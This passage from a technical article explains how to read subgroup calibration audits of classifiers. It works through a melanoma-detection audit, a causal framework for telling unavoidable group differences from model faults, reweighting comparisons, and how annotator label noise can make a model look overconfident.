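These results show that some miscalibration exists, but not how large it is or which age group it affects. The researchers set the tolerance to zero, so with thousands of images even a trivial error could be statistically significant. On the competition images, the test statistic was 127.33 for overestimated risk and 8.45 for underestimated risk. The researchers attribute this difference to the number of cases used in each test, so it doesn't measure the size of the errors. The winner's many false alarms, which they also cite, don't support overestimation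 because they were counted at a threshold that catches 95% of melanomas. Halving every probability would halve that threshold and leave the count unchanged.

The audit would have been much more informative if it had reported the mean predicted probability for each group. The counts give observed melanoma rates of 1.3% for patients under 50 (67 of 5,306) and 3.4% for older ones (194 of 5,676), so readers could then have calculated both calibration gaps. The apparently good result for skin type is also weak evidence, because some of the groups were very small. Dominique and colleagues say that limited data on darker skin may explain the result.

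### When is a difference the classifier's fault?

Even the best possible model usually scores differently in different groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that researchers should therefore state how they think the groups differ before treating a gap as a fault. They work out what an ideal model would do under several causal assumptions, including these:

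| Difference between groups | Ideal model that doesn't know the group |
|---|---|
| The mix of inputs differs, but the same input carries the same risk in both groups | Calibrated in both groups, usually with different Brier scores |
| An unmeasured factor makes the same input riskier in one group | Miscalibrated within the groups |
| The disease is more common in one group, but looks the same in both | Miscalibrated within the groups, but detects the same share of sick patients in each |

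In the last two cases, giving the model each patient's group as an input would restore calibration, but more training on the original inputs would not.

To test such explanations, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match a group on some variable, then compare the two. If the difference disappears, that variable can account for it. In US census data, differences in people's characteristics explained more of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

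In the 10,000-case example, every answer has a confidence of 0.90, so matching on confidence changes nothing. A different mix of confidences can't explain why 90% of all answers are right but only 41% of those in the rare stratum are. Matching on the inputs themselves works poorly for rare inputs, since few or no common inputs resemble them. Pfohl and colleagues warn that it can also hide a bad model, because if the same input carries the same risk in every group, even an arbitrarily poor model that ignores group membership will show no gap between groups after matching. Matching on inputs therefore can't distinguish errors caused by too little training data from unavoidable ones.

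A calibration gap on rare inputs is stronger evidence against a classifier than a difference in Brier scores. If the classifier's input determines whether a case is rare, a real gap means that the classifier could in principle give better probabilities, though perhaps not with the few rare examples its developers had.

The labels may also be wrong. Suppose a two-category classifier has a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, but annotators mislabel 10% of unusual images at random. Its measured accuracy on those images would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it would look overconfident by 0.08. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore treats subgroup audits as a way to decide where to investigate, not as proof that a model caused a disparity. In the 10,000-case example, a sensible next step would be to have experts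 relabel all 200 rare images without seeing the classifier's answers. Rechecking only the 118 counted as wrong could raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.
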